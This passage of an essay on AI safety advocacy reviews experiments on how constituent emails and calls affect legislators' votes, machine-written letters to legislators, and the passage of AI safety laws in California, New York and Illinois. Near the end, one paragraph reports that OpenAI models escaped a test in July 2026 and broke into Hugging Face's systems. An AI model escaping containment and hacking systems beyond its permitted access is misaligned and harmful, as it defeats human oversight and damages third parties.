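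He thought the most important of those choices was to ally with Democrats, above all Al Gore, without seeking similar alliances with rising Republicans. Opponents then united against two badly designed proposals. In 1993 President Clinton proposed the BTU tax, which taxed the energy in fuels rather than their greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. Congress dropped it, and Republicans campaigned against it on their way to winning the House in 1994. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Five months later the administration agreed to such a treaty in Kyoto, but it never submitted the treaty to the Senate for approval.

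Even then, Heninger argues, environmentalists could have limited the damage. Only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate change in 1995, so environmentalists might still have found allies at the others. Gore could have made the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* with a Republican such as McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. Environmental organisations also took positions on unrelated liberal causes and reliably endorsed one party, which discouraged conservatives who cared about the environment.

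The sequence of events fits Heninger's account, but it doesn't prove that different choices would have kept Republicans' support. Environmentalists had important Republican allies. Krupp worked with the Bush White House on acid rain, and one advocate told Skocpol, "We invested a lot in John McCain." McCain's environmental voting score still fell below that of his party's leaders in 2007, when he was competing for conservative votes in the presidential primaries. Friendship with a few politicians offers little protection if their donors and primary voters turn against the cause. The relationships Heninger recommends, with congressional staff and think tanks in both parties, might have lasted longer, but environmentalists never tried this on a large enough scale to find out. Heninger also cautions against drawing too much from a single movement.

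Heninger compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not yet taken sides. He advises campaigners to recruit people who are culturally unlike themselves, to stay out of unrelated disputes, and to draft bills carefully, since a flawed bill that loses can unite its opponents for years. He also advises them to state their uncertainty openly and to keep factual claims separate from the policies they want. When he wrote, polls already showed broad support for some AI regulation, but he warned that a ballot measure could still fail because most people were more uncertain than supportive and might change their minds once party leaders took positions.

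## Experiments on whether constituent contact changes votes

In every campaign described so far, something besides the campaign could explain the result. Bork faced a Senate with a Democratic majority, and the organisers of the Dirty Dozen list picked members who were already at risk of losing their seats. Groups aim their letters at legislators they think they can persuade, and people write most about issues that are already in the news. The legislators who get the most mail therefore differ from their colleagues before the mail arrives, so a difference in how they vote can't be attributed to the mail alone.

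For each legislator, a researcher would like to know

effect = vote if contacted − vote if not contacted

where a yes vote counts as 1 and a no vote as 0. Nobody can observe both votes, because a legislator either gets the calls or does not. A field experiment gets round this by assigning the calls at random. The two groups then differ only by luck in party, ideology and everything else, so the gap between their shares of yes votes estimates the average effect.

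Legislatures are small, so luck can still matter a lot. Its usual size is the standard error:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Here p is the share voting yes, n is the number of legislators, and subscripts 1 and 0 mark the contacted and uncontacted groups. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth. If a researcher splits 120 legislators evenly and about half of each group votes yes, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the estimate could be 18 points too high or too low. Researchers can reduce this error by pairing similar legislators before randomly assigning them, or by adjusting for party and past votes afterwards. They have less control over conversations between legislators. If contacted legislators persuade uncontacted ones, the comparison will understate the effect.

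### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan, a communication scholar at Michigan State University, ran one of these experiments with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020) describes how Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups. The coalition used its email software to ask supporters to write only to legislators in one group. Those legislators received about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that reviews this research for people who want to support AI safety bills and other causes.

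In *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023), Bergan estimates an effect of about 20 percentage points on critical votes. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but with only 120 legislators the true effect could be much smaller. Three emails could plausibly matter to a member of the New Hampshire House, who represents only about 3,000 people. In proportion to population, that is equivalent to about 760 emails from a congressional district.

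The 120 legislators were only part of a legislature of more than 400. New Hampshire passed its smoke-free law in 2007, by 17 votes to 7 in the Senate and 224 to 117 in the House. The emails may have changed some votes, but by then, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, voters had also replaced three senators who opposed the law with three who supported it.

Bergan's original 2009 paper suggested that phone calls might work better than emails, in a passage reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). In 2011 he and Rick Cole tested calls in Michigan, where the School-Community Health Alliance was campaigning for a bill that would require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who had killed himself after older students assaulted him.

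The experiment covered all 148 Michigan legislators. A consulting firm telephoned voters, read them a short script in favour of the bill, and connected those who agreed directly to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly set a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls for some legislators and none for the rest. Bergan reports that legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The emails in New Hampshire had a larger effect, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that email works better.

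More calls did not produce more votes. Legislators assigned 65 calls responded less than those assigned 22 or 33, but the difference could easily be chance. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most bills that a handful of calls is enough to influence them. He and Cole found no reliable difference in the calls' effect by party, gender or how close the legislator's last election had been. But with only 148 legislators, they could have missed all but very large differences, so the experiment gives a campaign little help in choosing which legislators to call.

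The callers were real constituents, but many had probably not thought about the bill until the firm phoned them, and the script gave only one side. An office's count of 22 calls therefore reflected the firm's work as well as public concern. McKissick made the same objection to the theory that letters show how much constituents care about an issue.

A British experiment shows how much constituent mail can depend on prompting. In 2019 the country's main anti-Brexit organisation wanted supporters to ask their members of Parliament for another referendum. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues studied 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with them. The organisation sent most of them one of four emails and sent none to a control group, although anyone could use the letter-writing tool on its website. Within a week, 3,373 of those who got an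 email had written to their MP, compared with 29 in the control group, according to an LSE summary. Only about 3 per cent of the whole list wrote. The experiment did not measure whether MPs listened.

### What 12 points would mean in a close vote

Suppose that a bill has 20 undecided legislators and that calls make each of them 12 points more likely to vote yes. The expected gain is

20 × 0.12 = 2.4 votes

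This is an average over many imaginary campaigns, and a real one could do much better or worse. If legislators respond independently and the calls put nobody off, the chance that exactly k of them switch from no to yes is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.12ᵏ × 0.88²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k legislators from 20. There is about an 8 per cent chance that nobody switches and an 8 per cent chance that five or more do. A sponsor who was three votes short would find them 44 per cent of the time.

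The 12 points are also uncertain. For an estimate of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, its standard error can be at most about 6 points. At that limit, the plausible range for the true effect runs from just above zero to 24 points, or from almost no votes to nearly five. The sponsor's chances change greatly within that range:

| True effect of the calls | Expected extra votes | Chance of gaining at least three |
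|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.8 | 4% |
| 12 points | 2.4 | 44% |
| 20 points | 4.0 | 79% |

This range understates the uncertainty. The Michigan estimate is an average over every legislator, including many whose votes no call would have changed. If only half of them were open to persuasion, the effect on that half would have been 24 points, so the effect on undecided legislators might be larger than the one used in the table. But small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, because lower estimates would not have been significant. Legislators also watch their party leaders and each other, so they may switch in groups, which makes both a complete failure and a large success more likely than the formula implies.

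### A poll without a campaign

A phone call from a constituent conveys both opinion and a hint of electoral risk. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested the effect of something closer to information alone. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts.

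The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. They were chosen at random, so voters adopting their legislator's position can't explain the difference, though it might explain the link between state opinion and senators' votes on Supreme Court nominees. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually are, and can be when they have reliable figures.

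New Mexico has only 112 legislators, and the experiment covered one session on an issue that few voters were following closely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is also mixed for interest groups, because a district poll helps them where their proposal is popular and hurts them where it is not. A group that sent out only the favourable results would give legislators good reason to doubt its other numbers.

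### Donors who asked for a meeting

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, wanted support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill, asking each for a meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman had the group call these people "local campaign donors" in a random third of the emails and "local constituents" in the rest.

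The representative or the chief of staff agreed to attend in 12.5 per cent of the offices that read about donors (about eight of 64) and 2.4 per cent of the others (about three of 127). If the wording had made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time. The gap for meetings with the representative in person (7.8 per cent against 2.4) was less certain, since one like it would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Offices that read about donors were only slightly more likely to grant a meeting with anyone at all (48 per cent against 43), and that difference could well be chance.

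Magee describes earlier laboratory experiments in which the political scientist Michelle Chin and colleagues asked congressional staff to draw up mock schedules. The staff favoured constituents but gave no significant advantage to people from PACs. This is compatible with the result of the CREDO experiment, despite the apparent conflict, because everyone CREDO proposed to bring was a constituent. Living in the district seems to help people get a meeting, and a record of giving helps them get one with someone senior.

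The experiment measured access rather than votes, and it does not show why donors did better. Offices may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or spoke for other party activists. Even so, if a campaign relies on ordinary constituents, they may mostly meet junior staff.

### Lobbyists with expert information

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report four experiments in which lobbyists gave legislators research on pending bills. The first, in 2016, involved 81 members of the lower house of a Southern state. A disabled veteran who lobbied as a volunteer met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four of sixteen bills to help veterans. A staff member of the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to 25 of another 29 legislators. The researchers then recorded which legislators cosponsored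 the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 16 per cent of the time without a briefing, 13.5 per cent after a briefing from the volunteer, and 27 per cent after one from the staff member. But by chance, the staff member had handled two popular bills more often than the volunteer had. After the researchers adjusted for this, the volunteer's effect was −1.2 percentage points (standard error 2.1) and the staff member's was +4.0 (standard error 3.1).

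Camp and colleagues conclude that information can persuade legislators, but that legislators are more cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The adjusted figures only weakly support the claim about the staff member, since the plausible range runs from about −2 to +10 points. Better evidence comes from Zelizer's experiment with the same staff member a year earlier, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, or 60 per cent. The volunteer's result is more informative, because it makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely, even though legislators knew the volunteer well and met them face to face.

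The other three experiments took place in a Northeastern state between 2016 and 2018, with about 200 legislators in each. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of an association of colleges, emailed legislators information about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. The estimated effects were −1.4 points, −0.9 points and, in the last experiment, where nobody in either group tweeted, zero. A second round of information did not help either.

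These are weaker tests than the first. In two of them, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but gave only some the research, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the research, not of the contact itself. Hardly any legislators in any group tweeted, and a legislator might support a grant programme without posting about it. The bills were also already written, and Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts little effect that late.

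Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. Yan found some evidence in 2020 that calls from constituents made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill, but a call from the group's employee had no such effect. In a study by Grose and colleagues, lobbying a legislator's staff changed the legislator's public position when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building.

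The experiments suggest that constituents are more effective than lobbyists at changing a legislator's public vote, but they cover only a handful of state bills. Camp and colleagues also raise what statisticians call the "piranha problem". Party leaders, donors, reporters, lobbyists and callers can't all have large and independent effects on the same votes, so some of the estimates must be too high or apply only in unusual conditions. The estimate that three emails had a 20-point effect could easily be one of these.

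### Whose opinions reach the office

Polls and calls can change votes only if legislators don't already know what their constituents think, and there is good evidence that they often don't. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior congressional staff in 2016 and found that their guesses about constituents' views were often badly wrong when compared with estimates of actual opinion. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, the survey asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors from 91 offices about five policies, including repeal of the Affordable Care Act.

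Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged constituent opinion by more. Those groups may have misled them, or staff with such views may have chosen those groups. The 91 offices that answered were only about a sixth of Congress and may not be typical.

Mail does not correct these errors reliably, because the people who write are not representative of the district. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told Congress that 22 per cent of American adults said they had contacted their member in the past year. He thought the true figure was nearer one in seven, because people tend to exaggerate how often they do this. College graduates were more likely to write. More than 40 per cent of those who had not contacted their member believed that members did not care about their concerns.

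People also prefer to write to politicians of their own party. In *Preaching to the Choir*, Broockman and Ryan (2016) surveyed residents of the seventeen states that then had one senator from each party. Respondents said they would rather contact the senator they agreed with, even about a missing Social Security payment, where ideology should not matter. What people say they would do is weak evidence, so the researchers also ran two field experiments with an interest group. People were more likely to sign a petition to a senator of their own party and to try to call that senator's office.

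In a third study, Broockman and Ryan compared House districts where one party had narrowly won with districts where it had narrowly lost. Such districts are otherwise much alike, so which party won is nearly random. Residents whose party had just lost were less likely to say they had contacted their representative. A Democrat and a Republican who represented the same voters in turn could therefore form quite different ideas of what those voters want.

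Legislators tend to discount messages they disagree with. Bergan describes survey experiments in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local officials to judge an invented letter that either supported or opposed a controversial policy. Officials who disagreed with the letter thought its writer knew less about the subject. In a similar study of the minimum wage, Bergan and two colleagues found that officials gave an opposing writer more credit for understanding the issue if the email summarised and cited research. Adding research takes little effort, but the officials were rating an imaginary person, and a better rating may not change a vote.

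### Form letters and personal messages

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of the constituent messages these offices receive are form emails from organised campaigns. In its polls, 79 per cent of professional grassroots organisers said mass email was their main way of contacting Congress, but only 3 per cent of congressional staff thought it had "a lot" of influence on an undecided member. Staff rated personal contact much higher. In the foundation's 2015 survey, 94 per cent said constituent visits would have some or a lot of influence. According to the Justice Roundtable, 92 per cent said the same of individually written emails.

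The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because one counts only "a lot" of influence and the other also counts "some". *Writing Your Representatives* points out that most staff said form messages had at least some influence. Staff also have an obvious reason to tell a pollster that they listen to constituents more than to lobbyists.

One reason staff discount form mail is that they doubt constituents agreed to send it. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, half of staff believed that groups sent identical messages without the knowledge or consent of the constituents named on them, and another quarter were unsure. An office with that doubt can learn little from a message about the named constituent's vote.

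Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that cheap email has made the volume of mail a weaker signal of how much constituents care about an issue. A group can now send ten thousand emails for about the price of a hundred. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* reports his finding that the number of messages had no effect on how legislators responded. This is consistent with the Michigan experiment, in which 65 calls had no more effect than 22.

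The New Hampshire emails had the largest estimated effect of all, even though *Writing Your Representatives* says most of them were probably form letters. This counts against dismissing form letters, but three emails are far fewer than the thousands some offices receive. A legislator who rarely hears from anyone may take a form letter as a sign that someone in the district cares, while an office that gets thousands learns little from one more. For a group with limited volunteers, this favours sending each office a few personal messages over another large batch of identical ones, though no experiment described here has directly compared their effects on votes.

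### Letters written by machines

With AI, a personal letter takes no more effort to produce than a form letter, because a language model can write every letter differently. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 21.7 million public comments on its internet rules. An organised campaign produced more than 8 million of them, and one college student's script produced 7 million. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique.

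In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice letters that were all different. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes the experiment. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing. The researchers gave these as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest language model, and had it write more. They emailed 32,398 letters, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

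Legislators answered the machine's letters only 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The rates were almost the same on gun control and health. Legislators answered the machine's letters slightly more often on education, though that could be chance, and about 4 points less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the letters contained obvious mistakes, including one that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter."

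The large number of emails makes this result much more precise than those from single legislatures, but the experiment measured only replies. An office may politely answer a letter that it never shows the legislator, so the experiment does not show that machine-written mail changes votes. The experiment also used a model that current systems have far surpassed. Mistakes like the single father's are now rare, so the small gap in 2020 probably overstates how well an office could tell machine-written letters from human ones today.

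Kreps and Kriner hoped that software would help offices detect machine-written text, and cited tools with close to 90 per cent accuracy. But if 100 of 1,000 letters are machine-written and the tool is right nine times in ten about both kinds, it will flag 90 machine-written letters and also 90 of the 900 written by people. Many real constituents now use chatbots to help them write, too. An office needs to know whether the sender exists, lives in the district and means what the letter says, none of which can be determined from the writing style.

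Evidence from 2026 concerns the amount of mail rather than its effect. In May, when a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions, far more than the previous record of 800. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports the operator's boast that the submissions totaled 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. The supporters were apparently real, so the council learned something about local opinion, but much less than 345,000 words would have indicated before AI. In June, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that some American agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that may have been AI-generated.

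The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that congressional staff use AI to sort constituent mail, among other tasks. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of a defence bill with the time stamp still attached. "Most staff use it," she wrote. If one program writes the letters and another summarises them, a legislator will learn very little from the volume of mail about how much anyone cares.

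Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to turn to district polls and town meetings instead. In Neblo's survey, only 21 per cent of respondents thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to communicate, which suggests that voters would welcome meetings more than further automation. A group that can bring twenty people to a district office would then have an advantage that a larger mailing list could not replace.

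### From obscure state bills to national fights

Bergan warns that calls would presumably have less effect on well-publicised and polarising issues. The anti-bullying bill got little press coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it, so a few calls could provide most of what a legislator knew about local opinion. On a prominent national bill, members have usually heard from party leaders, donors, lobbyists and reporters long before a volunteer calls.

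Congressional offices also get far more mail. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a 2013 count of 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week per office and guesses that the figure is now about 3,000. Twenty-two calls would be less than 1 per cent of that. The essay scales up the two Bergan experiments by population and also adjusts for how much attention Congress gets. It estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress (plausible range 810,000 to 17 million).

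The essay acknowledges that two experiments on one bill each are "not much to go on". A deeper problem is that it assumes each message adds the same small amount of influence, so a campaign one hundredth the size has one hundredth the chance of success. The Michigan result suggests otherwise, because getting any calls at all had an effect, but getting more calls did not increase it. If Congress works the same way, the first messages on a neglected issue could have far more influence than the model implies, while the millionth message on a well-known issue could have almost none.

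Neither experiment tested what happens when an equally determined opponent organizes its own calls in response. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the Michigan bill, but the calls did not set off a national counter-campaign. On contested federal issues the other side usually responds, which is one reason Baumgartner and colleagues found little relation between spending and success. The experiments therefore apply best to state bills and to minor provisions of larger bills, where few people have written to legislators and the parties have not yet taken sides.

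A researcher could not easily settle the question with an experiment in Congress. To have a good chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb requires

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / effect²

legislators in each group. If about half would vote yes anyway and the calls add 5 points, that is 1,600 in each group, or 3,200 altogether. If party and past votes explained four-fifths of the variation between members, 640 would be enough, but Congress has only 535. An effect of 5 points could still decide a close bill.

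## The campaigns for AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

A large majority of Americans supports AI regulation, as was true of background checks in 2013 and the nuclear freeze. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

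That December, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They first asked how strongly people agreed that AI "requires regulation". Agreement was strong everywhere, and strongest in China, Britain and the United States. Across the seven countries, people on the left and right gave much the same answers.

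The researchers then showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose the proposals that put safety first roughly 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Americans were among those who favoured safety most. The gap is far smaller than Gallup's, partly because people had other features to weigh and partly because "innovation" sounds more attractive than "fewer rules". The proposals also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, while the new state laws deal with catastrophes.

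Question wording made an even bigger difference to polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. In three polls that summer, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm. Between 59 and 70 per cent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new regulatory agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines. In that poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so they were reacting to the description they were given.

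None of these questions measured salience, because respondents didn't have to rank AI against issues such as the cost of living or health care. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said in September 2026 that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters he met at home, if not the top one, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Foster was campaigning for a new House committee on AI at the time, and voters who talk to their representative are not typical of the district. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where public opinion has shifted sharply after accidents. A legislator in 2024 or 2025 therefore had good reason to think AI safety was popular, but much less reason to think anyone would lose a seat over it.

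### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help to write and promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode. Sneha Revanur had founded Encode in 2020, aged 15, as a network of student volunteers.

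The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to expensive modified versions of them. Developers had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could sue a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

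*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that the bill would drive developers out of the state and discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

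Wiener made concessions before the final votes. He limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. In August he removed a proposed state agency and a criminal penalty for lying to it, and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

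The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

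### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Bengio, who had supported the bill, reviewed the group's draft, according to the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report came out in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It recommended that the state require developers to be more open, protect employees who report dangers, and encourage outside experts to test models.

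Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he rewrote it around the report's recommendations. It requires developers that have both more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above the same 10²⁶ threshold to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law does not require a kill switch or impose duties on computing companies.

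The text changed several times that summer. CSIS reports that Wiener added mandatory outside evaluations in July, but that the final version only requires developers to disclose whether they use them. Legislators also dropped a clause requiring the attorney general to report to them if smaller developers became dangerous. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But legislators also strengthened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Encode says it also negotiated coverage of models that companies use internally but don't release, which matters more now that the leading developers keep their strongest models private.

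Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest developers, so it doesn't address the smaller models that he had said might be just as dangerous. That makes it hard to accept his stated objection as the main reason for the veto. The two bills differ much more in how much they require of companies than in which companies they cover.

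Many companies had already promised to do most of what SB 53 requires. Twenty had signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including a promise to publish safety plans. Revanur concedes this in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, but argues that the law's main value is that it gives a large state the staff and experience to regulate AI quickly if the federal government does not. A legal duty can also make companies keep such promises. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantial tests for capabilities that could help terrorists.

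### OpenAI's subpoena

While the California legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit. In October 2025 Calvin wrote publicly that the subpoena demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode.

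Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was involved because Encode had taken Musk's side in court soon after the case began and had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said deputies commonly deliver them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying the company had only asked for the bill to match other standards.

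The brief gave OpenAI a reasonable ground for asking about Musk, but it does less to explain why OpenAI requested messages about a state bill unrelated to the restructuring. Even if OpenAI did not mean to intimidate anyone, a small group that expects a large company to read its messages may speak less freely to legislators. According to 80,000 Hours, Encode's staff worried about this.

The episode also brought Encode more attention than ever before. Revanur condemned the subpoena but with restraint, because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists again in every state where it worked, a concern that would have mattered less to a group that relied only on public anger.

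### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the state Senate, and Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. Encode campaigned for it. As first passed, the bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

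In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act, and by then California's SB 53 was law. She signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought most of it into line with SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. According to CSIS, the first version of the bill also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but these provisions were dropped amid industry opposition and later revisions.

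New York kept a shorter deadline than California, requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public will not see these reports, because they are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The largest developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. A new state office opened the registration website on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

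### Illinois requires outside audits

Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, both Democrats, modeled Illinois's SB 315 on California's and New York's laws. It covers the same large developers but also requires an independent auditor to check every year whether the developer has followed its own safety plan, a requirement that the other two states had dropped. The plan must also cover risks from models that the developer uses internally, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

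TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Didech and the legislature's AI working group looked into whether enough qualified auditors existed, and decided that specialist firms and the big accounting companies could do the work. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators then clarified auditors' qualifications and protected trade secrets in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws. They also stated that private citizens could not sue under the act, and delayed the audits until 2028.

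The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whistleblower protections and the duty to file basic information with the state begin in January 2027, and the safety plans and audits begin a year later.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later called supporting that entire bill an oversight and said the company had never favoured the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

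An OpenAI representative gave legislators another reason for supporting SB 315. The company preferred a federal law, she said, but matching laws in large states could set a national direction. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A developer that already has to comply with California's rules loses little when Illinois copies most of them, and avoids having to follow a different set.

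Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, helped shape the bill but acknowledged its limits. He told Dougherty that an auditor could confirm that a company did everything in its plan even if the model was still risky to release.

| Bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside audits | Deadline for reporting most incidents | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Every year | 72 hours | Required |
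| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional | 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in stages in January 2027 and January 2028 | Every year | 72 hours | None |

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. The New York law has a similar weakness. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is physically injured, which may not happen in a computer break-in.

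In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed the law, which contradicts Kwon's account. The next month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. It also supported two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September. The state will approve organisations that assess AI models and, from 2029, will bar unregistered auditors from checking whether companies comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared California's standards would differ from national and international ones.

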